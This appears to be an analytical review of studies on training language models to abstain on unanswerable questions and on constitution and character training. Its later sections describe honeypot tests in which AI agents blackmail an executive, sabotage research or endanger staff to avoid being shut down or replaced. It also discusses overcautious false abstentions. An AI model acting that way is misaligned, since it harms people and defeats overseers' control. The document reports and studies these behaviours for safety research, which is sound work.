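If a model would solve an answerable problem half the time and gives a particular problem probability u of being unanswerable, answering earns 0.5(1 − u) on average. Abstaining with the right explanation earns u − (1 − u), which is better only when u is above 60%. If the model can't identify the defect, abstaining earns 0.3u − (1 − u), so u has to exceed 83%.

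When a problem has an answer that the model can't find, these rewards do the opposite of R-Tuning. They deduct a point for "I don't know" but carry no penalty for a wrong guess. Training this way should make a model better at detecting flawed questions, but it doesn't encourage the model to say when a sound question is too hard for it.

### Why the explanation matters

One of Liang and colleagues' examples defines a number x through an equation and then asks for x² + y without defining y. A model that abstains at random on half of all questions would abstain on this one half the time, but it would be unlikely to explain by luck that y is undefined. A correct explanation therefore shows that the model found the defect, or can at least find it after abstaining. It also helps the user, who can then supply the missing value.

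The starting model abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in Abstain-Test, Liang and colleagues' own test, and correctly explained 6.4% of those abstentions. After training, it abstained on 68.1% and correctly explained 80.9% of those abstentions. OpenAI's o4-mini judged each explanation by comparing it with a reference. In a sample of 100, it agreed with human judges on 86% and tended to be stricter than they were.

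Abstain-Test is close to the training data. It draws on the same AbstentionBench sets as the fine-tuning examples, and on held-out SUM problems. DeepSeek-V3 supplied both the explanations that the model imitated and the references used for grading, so a model that had learned DeepSeek-V3's usual diagnosis for each type of defect would do well.

Some abstentions scored as correct are also questionable evidence of better judgment. One test question is whether we can get a banana or an orange from an apple tree. Other models answered "Apple", while Abstain-R1 abstained and explained that neither option fits. Both replies show that the model detected the problem, but only the abstention counts as correct.

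### What each part of the training contributed

Liang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the training removed or changed. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from their rates on Abstain-Test. "Explained" is the share of all unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and gave the right explanation.

| Version | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ | c | Explained | Accuracy, answerable |
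|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 18.8% | −0.4 | +1.1 | 0.6% | 48.8% |
| Starting model, five examples in prompt | 59.2% | 23.2% | 1.0 | +0.2 | 44.4% | 50.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 51.9% | 17.3% | 1.0 | +0.4 | 37.0% | 55.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, SUM problems added | 78.4% | 24.1% | 1.5 | 0.0 | 63.6% | 47.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1% | 12.5% | 1.5 | +0.4 | 8.5% | 53.3% |
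| Abstain-R1 (both) | 68.1% | 20.4% | 1.3 | +0.2 | 55.1% | 57.2% |
| Both, no penalty for false abstention | 82.4% | 36.2% | 1.3 | −0.3 | 63.8% | 46.1% |
| Both, no unanswerable questions | 4.4% | 0.5% | 0.9 | +2.1 | 3.1% | 67.5% |

A d′ below zero means the starting model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. A model that couldn't tell them apart would score about zero, so this result probably reflects trouble with the required format as well as poor judgment. The rise from −0.4 to 1.3 therefore overstates what the model learned.

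The second row gives a fairer baseline. Liang and colleagues put five worked examples in the prompt, only one of them unanswerable, and the untrained model's d′ rose to 1.0. It also properly explained three-quarters of its correct abstentions. So most of the apparent gain was available without changing any weights, which is strong evidence that training mainly taught the model to use distinctions it could already make. Training raised d′ about 0.3 higher than the examples did, a modest but real sign of better discrimination.

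The model trained with reinforcement learning alone had one of the highest values of d′, but it explained only 13% of its correct abstentions. A model can evidently separate answerable from unanswerable questions without saying what distinguishes them, so a missing explanation is weak evidence against judgment, even though a correct one is good evidence for it. The ability to explain came mostly from the supervised examples. When Liang and colleagues removed the reward for explanations but kept everything else, the share of unanswerable questions that the model explained fell only from 55.1% to 50.2%.

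The penalty for false abstention affected almost only the criterion, which is how readily the model abstains. Without the penalty, the model abstained far more often on both answerable and unanswerable questions and got fewer answerable ones right, but d′, which measures how well it distinguishes the two types, stayed at 1.3.

Liang and colleagues conclude that the training preserved performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the last row suggests that including unanswerable questions limited this gain, since the version that never saw one reached 67.5% and almost never abstained. If Abstain-R1's other answers were about as good as that version's, roughly half of the answers it withheld on answerable questions would have been right.

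Abstain-R1 abstained on 68.1% of unanswerable questions, compared with 58.4% for the larger DeepSeek-V3. Liang and colleagues present this as evidence that targeted training can beat scale. But DeepSeek-V3 wrongly abstained on only 10.9% of answerable questions, and its d′ of 1.4 was slightly higher than Abstain-R1's. Abstain-R1 therefore caught more unanswerable questions because it abstained more readily, not because it was better at telling them from answerable ones.

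The gains also depended on the subject. The study's clearest gain in discrimination was in mathematics, which dominated the reinforcement learning. Correct abstentions there rose from 6.4% to 68.6%, while false ones fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. On questions of world knowledge, correct abstentions rose by 38 percentage points and false ones by 17.5, leaving d′ at only 0.5. On ethical questions, correct abstentions rose from 8% to 31%, but false ones also rose, from zero to 8%.

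The gain was smaller on Abstain-QA, a multiple-choice test absent from the training data. Correct abstentions rose from 30.0% to 40.1% and false ones from 15.3% to 16.8%, so d′ rose from 0.5 to 0.7. Most of this gain came from questions about people, places and other entities. On questions about Carnatic music, the classical music of southern India, d′ rose only from 0.1 to 0.2. Liang and colleagues also report that correct abstentions rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on a third test, SelfAware. Without the false abstention rate on that test's 2,337 answerable questions, we cannot rule out that this increase came from a change in the criterion alone.

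### TIAR: a stronger push in the same direction

Pan and colleagues' method, TIAR, returns to questions that have answers the model may not know. It builds on TruthRL, which rewards a right answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. During training, the model answers each question eight times, and the algorithm reinforces responses that score above the group's average. TIAR estimates how hard the question is for the model from the attempts that gave an answer:

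p̂ = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers).

It then adds 1 − 2p̂ to the learning signal for each abstention, where p̂ is the fraction of attempts that were right. This term falls from +1 if every attempt was wrong to −1 if every attempt was right, so it rewards abstaining on hard questions and penalizes it on easy ones.

Suppose one of eight responses is right, five are wrong and two are abstentions. Under TruthRL's rewards, the average is −0.5, so an abstention scores above average and its learning signal after rescaling is about +0.7. TIAR adds 1 − 2/6, or 0.67, which nearly doubles the push toward abstaining. If five were right and one wrong, TIAR would nearly double the push away from abstaining.

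TruthRL already adjusts for difficulty by comparing each response with its group's average, although Pan and colleagues argue that it treats all questions as equally difficult. The term that TIAR adds changes sign when p̂ is 50%, which is where answering and abstaining have the same expected reward under TruthRL. TIAR therefore strengthens the existing incentives without moving the point at which a model should abstain, and there is no strong theoretical reason to expect a model trained with it to abstain on different questions.

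An earlier version of TIAR changed the reward, which raised the group average on hard questions and so weakened the signal for the rare right answers. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points. TIAR avoids this by adjusting only the abstentions, after the algorithm has compared the responses.

The training used 656 factual questions, and Pan and colleagues tested the models on AbstentionBench. The table gives recall (the correct abstention rate) and then precision for one question set of each type.

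| Question set | Llama 3.1 8B: TruthRL | Llama 3.1 8B: TIAR | Qwen3-8B: TruthRL | Qwen3-8B: TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown to anyone | 100 / 92 | 100 / 96 | 100 / 74 | 100 / 66 |
| Too little said about the people involved | 92 / 79 | 92 / 78 | 85 / 98 | 85 / 98 |
| Facts that may be out of date | 76 / 74 | 75 / 74 | 83 / 80 | 81 / 80 |
| Mathematics with missing information | 66 / 99 | 64 / 99 | 98 / 89 | 98 / 91 |
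| False premise | 47 / 76 | 47 / 77 | 88 / 72 | 90 / 72 |
| Controversial topics | 67 / 86 | 70 / 84 | 92 / 82 | 91 / 84 |

The two methods differ by no more than about three points in almost every comparison. The largest differences are in the first row, but that set is tiny. Its percentages are consistent with 23 unanswerable questions. If so, Llama's precision rose from 92% to 96% because the model made one false abstention instead of two.

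Pan and colleagues claim in their abstract that TIAR has the best F1 score, which combines recall and precision, in five of six categories. But in these results, TIAR has the best score outright in only one category with Llama and two with Qwen. It beat TruthRL on 17 of the 31 question sets, close to the half expected by chance.

Each result also comes from a single training run. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on questions about changing facts was 54% without the added term, 37% with the term at 30% of its usual weight, and 55% at full weight. They conclude that a small weight destabilizes training. Chance variation between runs is at least as likely an explanation, and variation that large would obscure the differences in the table.

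For questions with false premises, the starting model mattered more than the training method. Pan and colleagues' version of R-Tuning reached 46% recall with Llama and 90% with Qwen. DPO, TruthRL and TIAR showed similar gaps, and fine-tuning only on a model's own correct responses left a gap of about 25 points. The report gives no results for either model before training and no false abstention rates, so it shows how the methods' results compare but not how much any of them improved the models' judgment.

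### Questions about time

Abstention training can also fail to carry over to new tasks. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on TimeQA, a dataset of questions about facts that hold for limited periods, with a passage supplied for each question. One question asks who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered Pierre Fabre, but the dataset lists him as her husband only from 1968, so the right response was "No Answer".

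Some models received only supervised fine-tuning on the dataset. Others first learned from worked reasoning written by OpenAI's o1, then went through reinforcement learning. Zhou and colleagues tested whether abstention carried over to 3,000 questions from SQuAD, a reading test with no special focus on time. About half had no answer in the passage. The rates below are calculated from their counts for models trained on TimeQA's easier questions.

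| Model | Correct abstentions | False abstentions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 12.6% | 1.3% | 1.1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 22.5% | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B before training | 82.7% | 71.3% | 0.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 68.7% | 45.3% | 0.6 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3 |

The larger model's correct abstentions rose by 57 percentage points, nearly all because it adopted a lower criterion for abstaining. Its d′, which measures how well it distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones, rose only from 1.08 to 1.26. Training made the smaller model abstain less, and both models ended up abstaining on about 69% of the unanswerable questions. The models seem to have carried over a general readiness to abstain, with a small improvement in choosing when to do so.

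That new criterion may still be useful, because the larger model answered 87% of the unanswerable questions before training, and many users would accept more false abstentions to reduce this. The training transferred less well to two multiple-choice tests from which Zhou and colleagues had removed some of the right options. The larger model's correct abstentions rose only from 7% to 17% on one test and from 3% to 14% on the other.

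After reinforcement learning, the smaller model almost stopped abstaining on SQuAD. For example, one passage said that pharmacy organizations in the Netherlands often use the Bowl of Hygieia as a symbol. Asked which country no longer uses it, the model answered "Netherlands". The model abstained on less than 1% of both answerable and unanswerable questions, so the d′ of 0.3 is too uncertain to show whether it could no longer tell them apart or could still do so but answered anyway.

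The rewards help explain this overconfidence. A right answer earned up to 2 points, a correct abstention earned 1, and a wrong answer or an abstention on an answerable question earned 0. Only 12.4% of the training questions were unanswerable, so the model could gain much more reward by learning to answer than by learning to abstain. On TimeQA itself, the model abstained on 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones.

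Zhou and colleagues then raised the unanswerable share of the training data to 50%, and the model abstained on every question in the test. Its correct abstention rate was 100%, but its d′ was zero because it didn't distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Abstain-R1, trained with 30% unanswerable questions and a penalty for false abstention, neither always answered nor always abstained. Reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce overconfidence, but it can easily reward a model more for always answering, or never answering, than for telling the two kinds of question apart.

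### Training a model to check answers

A developer can also leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to decide which answers to show. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), using Qwen3-14B and short factual questions. Each question came with a confidence threshold τ. A right answer scored 1 − τ, a wrong answer −τ and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule on a different scale.

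For the first approach, they trained the model with this score as its reward, in four variants. For the second, they collected four answers from the untrained model to each of 2,000 trivia questions and marked them right or wrong. They then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, on the same model to predict those marks from the question and answer alone. They converted this selector's prediction to a probability, and the system showed an answer only if the probability exceeded τ. As a simpler alternative, they used a filter based on the untrained model's own estimate that its answer was true, also converted to a probability.

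The results are averages across two thresholds, 65% and 85%, that the trained models had not seen. The training questions come from TriviaQA, and NQ-Open is a separate set of factual questions.

| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Errors among answers | Score | NQ-Open: answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
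| Best variant of reinforcement learning | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter on untrained model's confidence | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

Out of every 100 TriviaQA questions, the filter showed about 16 right answers and the selector about 26, and each showed between four and five wrong ones. Lowering the filter's threshold couldn't have produced this gain, because it would also have let through more wrong answers. At the 65% threshold, both methods answered about 40% of the questions, with an error rate of 23.0% for the filter and 16.2% for the selector. AUROC, measured before either method withheld any answers, was 0.78 for the filter and 0.85 for the selector.

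Terven and colleagues also used the selector's 8,000 labeled answers to rescale the filter's confidence. This made no difference, so the selector must have learned to use information that the original confidence estimate didn't capture. It is hard to say whether that counts as a new ability, since the information may have been in the model's activations all along. Either way, post-training improved the model's judgment about which answers to trust. The selector is a trained version of the same model, so the comparison shows that training the model to check answers worked better than training it to decide while answering.

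Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, and all four variants scored far better than the untrained model did when told the threshold. But none of the four had a higher average score on TriviaQA than the simple filter on the untrained model's confidence. The results were inconclusive only about the differences between the variants, which changed direction from one training run to another.

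The threshold also had little effect on the trained models. Raising it from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions answered by about two percentage points in the best variant, while the selector's share fell from about 41% to 21%. Moon similarly found that small models abstained at about the same rate whatever threshold he stated.

Terven and colleagues identify one difficulty with learning from such rewards. The algorithm compares several responses to the same question. If all the responses are answers, a higher threshold lowers every score by the same amount and the comparison stays the same. So the model can learn about the penalty for answering only from questions on which it sometimes abstains. RLCR had a similar problem with confidence scores that a model rarely states.

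The selector's ranking of answers transferred to NQ-Open, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with 0.65 for the untrained model's confidence. Its probabilities transferred less well. At thresholds of 65% and 85%, only 57% of the answers it showed were right, so it scored below a system that always abstains.

Grading errors account for part of that shortfall. A human reviewer, assisted by ChatGPT, checked 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that automatic matching had marked as wrong. Correcting these raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On TriviaQA, the selector's advantage over the filter hardly changed.

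### Abstention-trained models on DeclineCraft

Thakur and colleagues used questions about Minecraft to test whether abstention training works on an unfamiliar subject. They generated the questions with the model whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording, so phrasing gives a trained model little help. The three abstention-trained models reached a correct abstention rate of nearly 90%, but they also wrongly abstained much more often, so at least part of that rate comes from a greater tendency to abstain on any question.

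Whether they also discriminate better depends on how many more. For comparison, the 27 released models' average rates with retrieved passages (56% correct abstentions and 3% false ones), treated as those of a single model under the same equal-variance assumption, give

d′ = z(56%) − z(3%) = 0.15 + 1.88 ≈ 2.0.

A model that abstains on 90% of unanswerable questions reaches the same d′ only if it also abstains on about 23% of answerable ones. If it abstained on 10% of answerable questions, its d′ would be 2.6, a clear improvement. If it abstained on 50% of them, its d′ would be 1.3, and it would be worse at telling the questions apart than a typical released model that abstains on barely half of the unanswerable ones. Fine-tuning could still have improved a weak starting model, so a fine-tuned model should be compared with the same model before its abstention training.

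A few false abstentions on this benchmark are reasonable. For 9% of the answerable questions, the search for relevant passages missed the one containing the answer, and a model that hadn't learned the answer elsewhere would be right to say it doesn't know. These cases are too few to justify declining a large share of the answerable questions.

### Which designs improved discrimination

The two clearest improvements in telling when to answer and when to abstain came from training on closely contrasting examples. Abstain-R1 trained on pairs of math problems, one with an answer and one without, and Terven and colleagues' selector trained on right and wrong answers to the same kinds of question. Both training methods penalized unnecessary caution, so simply abstaining more often would not have helped. Outside the subject it was trained on, Abstain-R1 improved less, and the selector's probabilities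 needed recalibration.

Supervised fine-tuning on TimeQA and removing Abstain-R1's penalty for false abstention both mostly changed the models' threshold for abstaining. If a model's only problem is that it is too reluctant to abstain, changing this threshold may be enough, and there are ways to do so that take less computation. Dong and colleagues changed models' thresholds for using tools by adding a fixed direction to their internal activations, without changing any weights.

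The published rates for TIAR and the SelfAware test don't establish whether training improved the models' judgment. A report can settle this by giving the same model's correct and false abstention rates before and after training. It should also include a baseline with a few worked examples in the prompt, because such examples accounted for most of Abstain-R1's apparent gain.

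## Experiments that train models on ethical principles and character

Rewarding a model for accurate confidence and correct abstention requires known answers, which moral dilemmas lack. Developers instead write down the principles and character they want a model to have, in a document called a constitution, and train the model on text that expresses them. In several experiments, this sharply reduced harmful behavior, even in situations unlike the training examples. It is harder to establish whether the models also got better at moral reasoning, because most of the tests only check that a model avoids clearly wrong actions.

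The most detailed of these experiments used *Claude's Constitution*, in which Anthropic describes the character it wants its assistant, Claude, to have. The company wants Claude to be a "good, wise, and virtuous agent", and it generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules because situations often arise that rules don't cover.

### Right choices with and without reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional tests called honeypots, the model acts as an AI agent with a goal and comes across an unethical way to achieve it or to avoid being shut down. In one test, the agent learns from emails that an executive named Kyle plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Three of the honeypots gave the model a chance to commit blackmail,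 sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and Claude Sonnet 4 made the harmful choice 22% of the time on average.

The researchers first tried training the model on examples of good choices. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which, according to a judge model, the assistant had resisted the temptation. Supervised fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%, although every example showed the desired behavior in a situation much like the test. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe this model was poor at identifying appropriate behavior in such settings.

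The researchers then changed the content of the responses by adding an instruction to the system prompt while generating the transcripts and removing it before training. The most effective instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. They again kept only transcripts in which the model made the right choice, but the responses now contained more reasoning about the model's ethical obligations. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data.

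Both sets of transcripts showed the right choice, so the difference between 15% and 3% must come from the rest of the text. This is good evidence that a model learns from the reasons in its training examples as well as the actions. But the instruction also added specific commitments, such as transparency and deference to people, which a model could adopt without reasoning any better. A useful control would attach the same ethical language to the wrong dilemmas, so that the reasons no longer supported the choice. This would be similar to Dong and colleagues' control with shuffled answers.

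### Advice on other people's dilemmas

Training on scenarios that resemble a test may fix only what the test measures. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built conversations in which the assistant only gives advice, and the user faces the dilemma of whether to reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. Claude drafted each scenario, rewrote the prompt to sound more natural, and then answered it after it was told to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude then read the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit that section better.

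| Training data | Harmful choices in the honeypots |
|---|---|
| None (Claude Sonnet 4) | 22% |
| Right choices in similar scenarios, 30M tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning, about 30M tokens | about 3% |
| The same, about 85M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas, 3M tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without rewriting the prompts | 2% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the responses | 19% |

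Training on the advice set worked as well as training on the largest set of honeypot scenarios, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much data. It also transferred to a different task, as the model was trained to advise people but tested on acting through software tools. On an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of misbehavior, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot set.

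Without the final rewrite, the advice barely helped. The model that wrote the responses had already been told to follow the constitution, so a general instruction to be ethical was not enough. The rewrite gave Claude a specific passage to apply and a second attempt.

In one transcript of this advice, which the researchers chose at random, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks how far to raise the limit on automated defenses. Defenses that could affect more than 10% of capacity currently need human approval. An earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, but attackers are now exploiting the delay that approval causes. The assistant declines to name a number because it doesn't know the grid's design. It suggests letting reversible measures run automatically, keeping human approval for anything that could seriously disrupt service, and checking whether the limit or the approval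 process is causing the delay. This is more useful than a general warning to be careful, and it identifies the missing information much as a good answer to the dog's owner would.

The trained model also looks more thoughtful in the blackmail test. In a typical response before training, the model called blackmail an ethical gray area, then chose it because its primary goal was to serve American interests. After training on advice, the model listed five options, rejected both blackmail and exposing the affair, noted that the company's leaders had approved the wipe, and accepted the decision. The approval is morally relevant, and a model with good judgment would respond differently if Kyle were acting without permission or destroying evidence of a crime. Kutasov and colleagues did not report a version that changed those facts, so the test can't show whether the approval affected the model's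 decision or only appeared in its explanation.

Claude Sonnet 4 also wrote the advice that it was then trained on, so the improvement didn't come from imitating a more capable model. The model could already produce such responses with the constitution in its prompt and a chance to revise, and training made it behave similarly without that help. This looks more like better use of an existing ability than a new one. Another result supports this interpretation. Anthropic's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, and adding descriptions of tools to those exercises led to faster improvement on the honeypots, even though the tools were of no use in the exercises. The model apparently failed at first partly because, when it had tools, it didn't apply the caution it had learned in conversation.

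### Constitutional documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4 misbehaved partly because it treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would. In the research sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 did more harm when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

The researchers tried to change this expectation by training a base model on documents, in the same way as on ordinary text, before giving it a small amount of generic chat training. Language models wrote the documents, which were fiction about AIs that behave well and discussions of Claude's constitution in the form of blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. With a large set of documents and an emphasis on positive stories, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. These figures come from the blackmail test alone and from a different starting model, so they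 aren't comparable with the 22% average.

Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations in which a character set boundaries or handled criticism calmly, and they narrated what the character was thinking. None were about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological detail mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

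A model trained this way might be able to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check, Kutasov and colleagues tested models trained on different sets of documents, measuring how well they recalled the constitution, how well they answered open-ended questions about values, and how often they committed blackmail. Models with better recall also gave better open-ended answers and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models had partly internalized the content.

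The correlation between recall and behavior is weaker evidence than it seems, because the models were trained on different numbers of documents, and training on more could improve recall and behavior separately. Kutasov and colleagues also mention that reinforcement learning improved recall without improving the open-ended scores. The low blackmail rates are better evidence because the constitution doesn't include the test scenarios, so the model had to apply it to a new case.

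In a second check, models' scores on the open-ended questions clearly differed depending on whether the researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". The difference remained after training on high-quality first-person answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. The researchers take this to mean that the model doesn't fully identify with the character it has learned about.

Later training could also erase these gains. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller model, three of which had read the constitutional documents, and trained them all with reinforcement learning. The versions with constitutional training started ahead, stayed ahead and continued to improve. But this reinforcement learning targeted harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo the gains. A harder test would use long training on tasks such as programming, where a model might learn to pursue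 a goal by any means. In a separate experiment, Claude devised training methods to correct narrower alignment failures, and Anthropic also left open whether later training would erase those gains.

### The same examples, different values

An example of good behavior is usually compatible with several reasons for it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with two specifications, documents much like constitutions, that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One attributed the preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things. They trained two copies of the Llama 3.1 8B base model, each on documents discussing a different specification, and then fine-tuned both identically on the cheese preferences.

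The first model generalized to favoring cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the second generalized to more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Both were trained on the same cheese examples, so the difference came from the explanations in the documents used for earlier training. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

Li and colleagues applied the method to tests in which an email agent discovers it may be replaced and can leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. Their specification explained why fear of termination can distort judgment, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary conversations. Harmful behavior fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning on conversations that included written-out reasoning, without the earlier documents, left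 the rates at 48% and 14%. With much more fine-tuning data, though, both methods brought the rate close to zero in Qwen3-32B.

They also tested whether explanations work better than rules, using three specifications that shared five core rules. The first stated only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third added detailed subrules instead of explanations and was as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced harmful behavior. Explanations had the clearest advantage in reducing how often models reinterpreted their own safety policies to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%, so the advantage over subrules was small.

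Avoiding such misreadings is a form of judgment because it requires understanding what a rule is for. But the cheese experiment shows that the same method can teach whatever values the specification contains, so the quality of those values depends on the people who wrote it.

### Four ethical theories, similar safety gains

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained one model on four constitutions. The first three came from consequentialism, which judges actions by their results; deontology, which holds that some duties apply whatever the results; and virtue ethics, which centers on good character. The fourth, called Subordinate, adapted Aristotle's account of the natural slave to describe an AI that leaves all ultimate goals to humans.

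The researchers started from a version of Mistral 7B trained only to be helpful. When it answered a harmful request, such as how to ruin a coworker's reputation, a larger model criticized the answer according to one of the constitutions and rewrote it. The researchers then trained the helpful version on 500 rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones. They trained some models on a wide range of harmful requests, and others on requests involving only harassment or only illegal acts.

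On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, more than 90% of the starting model's answers were unsafe. Training with any of the constitutions lowered this share, and the gains extended to kinds of harm that the narrowly trained models hadn't seen. The smallest reduction was about 56 percentage points, for a Subordinate model trained on harassment requests.

This is impressive generalization, but it is weak evidence of moral reasoning. All four constitutions imply that a model should refuse such requests, so HarmBench can't show which one teaches a model to reason well. A model could score well on it and still give bad advice to the school-bus driver's friend, whose question is harder because a theory that gives great weight to promises and one that counts only results could support different answers.

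The constitutions did affect what the models said in distinct ways. Del Pinal and colleagues tested which of 360 statements about ethics each model would endorse. The consequentialist models tended to endorse utilitarian statements and the deontological ones statements about duty, even after training on a single kind of harm. The starting model already agreed with virtue ethics, so that constitution had less room to show an effect. These results rule out the idea that all four constitutions merely made the model generically nice, but endorsing a theory is much easier than applying it to a case.

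The Subordinate model trained on the full range of requests hedged so much that it rarely agreed with statements about deferring to authority, although deference was the main theme of its constitution. It explicitly disagreed with only 5% of them, but this is weak evidence of a deferential character because it almost never disagreed with statements in the other categories either. Training had apparently changed its style by teaching it to avoid taking positions, which made its values harder to measure.

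### Character training and what a prompt can do

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open version of a method that AI companies use to give assistants stable traits. They applied it to three small post-trained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and 11 characters, including loving, sarcastic, poetic and deliberately malicious ones. The method has three steps:

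1. The researchers write a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as a humorous character's claim to find thoughtful ways to bring levity to serious topics.
2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts with the constitution in view, and the small model answers them without it. DPO then trains the small model to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.
3. The small model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and holds 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text reinforces details that the constitution left out.

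To measure the result without asking the models to describe themselves, the researchers told each model to choose one of two traits, such as pedantic or supportive, and adopt it in its response. A judge model then guessed which trait it had chosen. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' rankings of about 150 traits more alike, raising the average correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. The models also became less likely to choose opposing traits that the constitution hadn't mentioned, so they had learned more than a list of phrases.

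The new characters persisted under pressure. In one test, the original model gave the first answer in a conversation, and the trained model answered when the user then said "Tell me more". A classifier tried to identify the intended character from that second answer. Its F1 score, which is 1 when it makes no mistakes, was 0.95 for Llama after all three steps and 0.79 without the reflections and self-conversations.

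Maiya and colleagues describe the change as affecting how the models respond more than what they say. When a user asks where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic models all decline, each in its own voice. The researchers trained the malicious character with the same method, so the method can make either good or bad traits persist.

The better-sounding characters also did not become more truthful. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model prefers true answers to common misconceptions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 54.7% to 47.9% with a character devoted to human flourishing, which is supposed to tell hard truths, and to 47.4% with the loving character. With the flourishing character, Llama's score fell by 3 points and Gemma's barely changed. The researchers conclude that training did not degrade the models' abilities. This is broadly right for their other benchmarks but overlooks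 Qwen's drop of about 7 points on TruthfulQA.

*EigenBench* offers an outside test of the loving character. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, had models compare one another's responses to everyday questions according to a constitution, and combined the verdicts into scores:

t_j = Σ t_i T_ij

Here T_ij measures how strongly judge i favors the responses of model j, and t_i is judge i's own score, so the verdicts of high-scoring models count for more. Chang and colleagues converted the scores to the Elo scale used in chess, with 1500 as the group's average.

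| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Score for the loving constitution |
|---|---|
| Original | 1426 |
| Original, with the constitution in its prompt | 1579 |
| After character training | 1573 |

Training raised the score by 147 points, but a prompt raised it just as much, so on this measure the model could already behave lovingly when asked to. Worked examples in a prompt likewise produced most of Abstain-R1's gain.

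Training makes a model's character more persistent than prompting does. When Maiya and colleagues told models to drop any role-play and respond naturally, the prompted ones often reverted to a generic assistant, while the trained ones usually stayed in character. A judge model also found the trained versions more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama and 93% for Qwen, but only 57% for Gemma. Persistence matters for moral advice because a principle isn't much use if the model drops it when a user objects, though a more consistent model isn't necessarily wiser.

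The published results don't include Claude Sonnet 4's score on the honeypot tests with the constitution in its prompt. That score would show how much of the drop from 22% to 1% required training.

### Safe conduct and wise conduct

The honeypot rates count only one kind of error, harmful acts that the model should have avoided, so a model that never did anything drastic would score perfectly. Reporting correct abstentions without false ones has the same weakness.

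Suppose an AI agent handling a school-bus company's email learns that a driver has hidden his seizures. A sensible agent would at least alert the person responsible for safety, while one that had learned only to avoid intervening would go on answering email. Both would pass a test that checks only for blackmail. A better test would pair cases in which a report is justified with similar ones in which it isn't, and count both missed reports and unjustified ones.

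Anthropic's constitution also ranks safety above ethics. Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight even when Claude is confident that its ethical reasoning supports doing so. Anthropic argues that training is imperfect, so a model's values or beliefs may be wrong in ways it can't detect. This policy is sensible while nobody can verify a model's judgment. But a model that accepts its shutdown may be following this priority without having weighed the case well, so its acceptance is better evidence of safe conduct than of wisdom.

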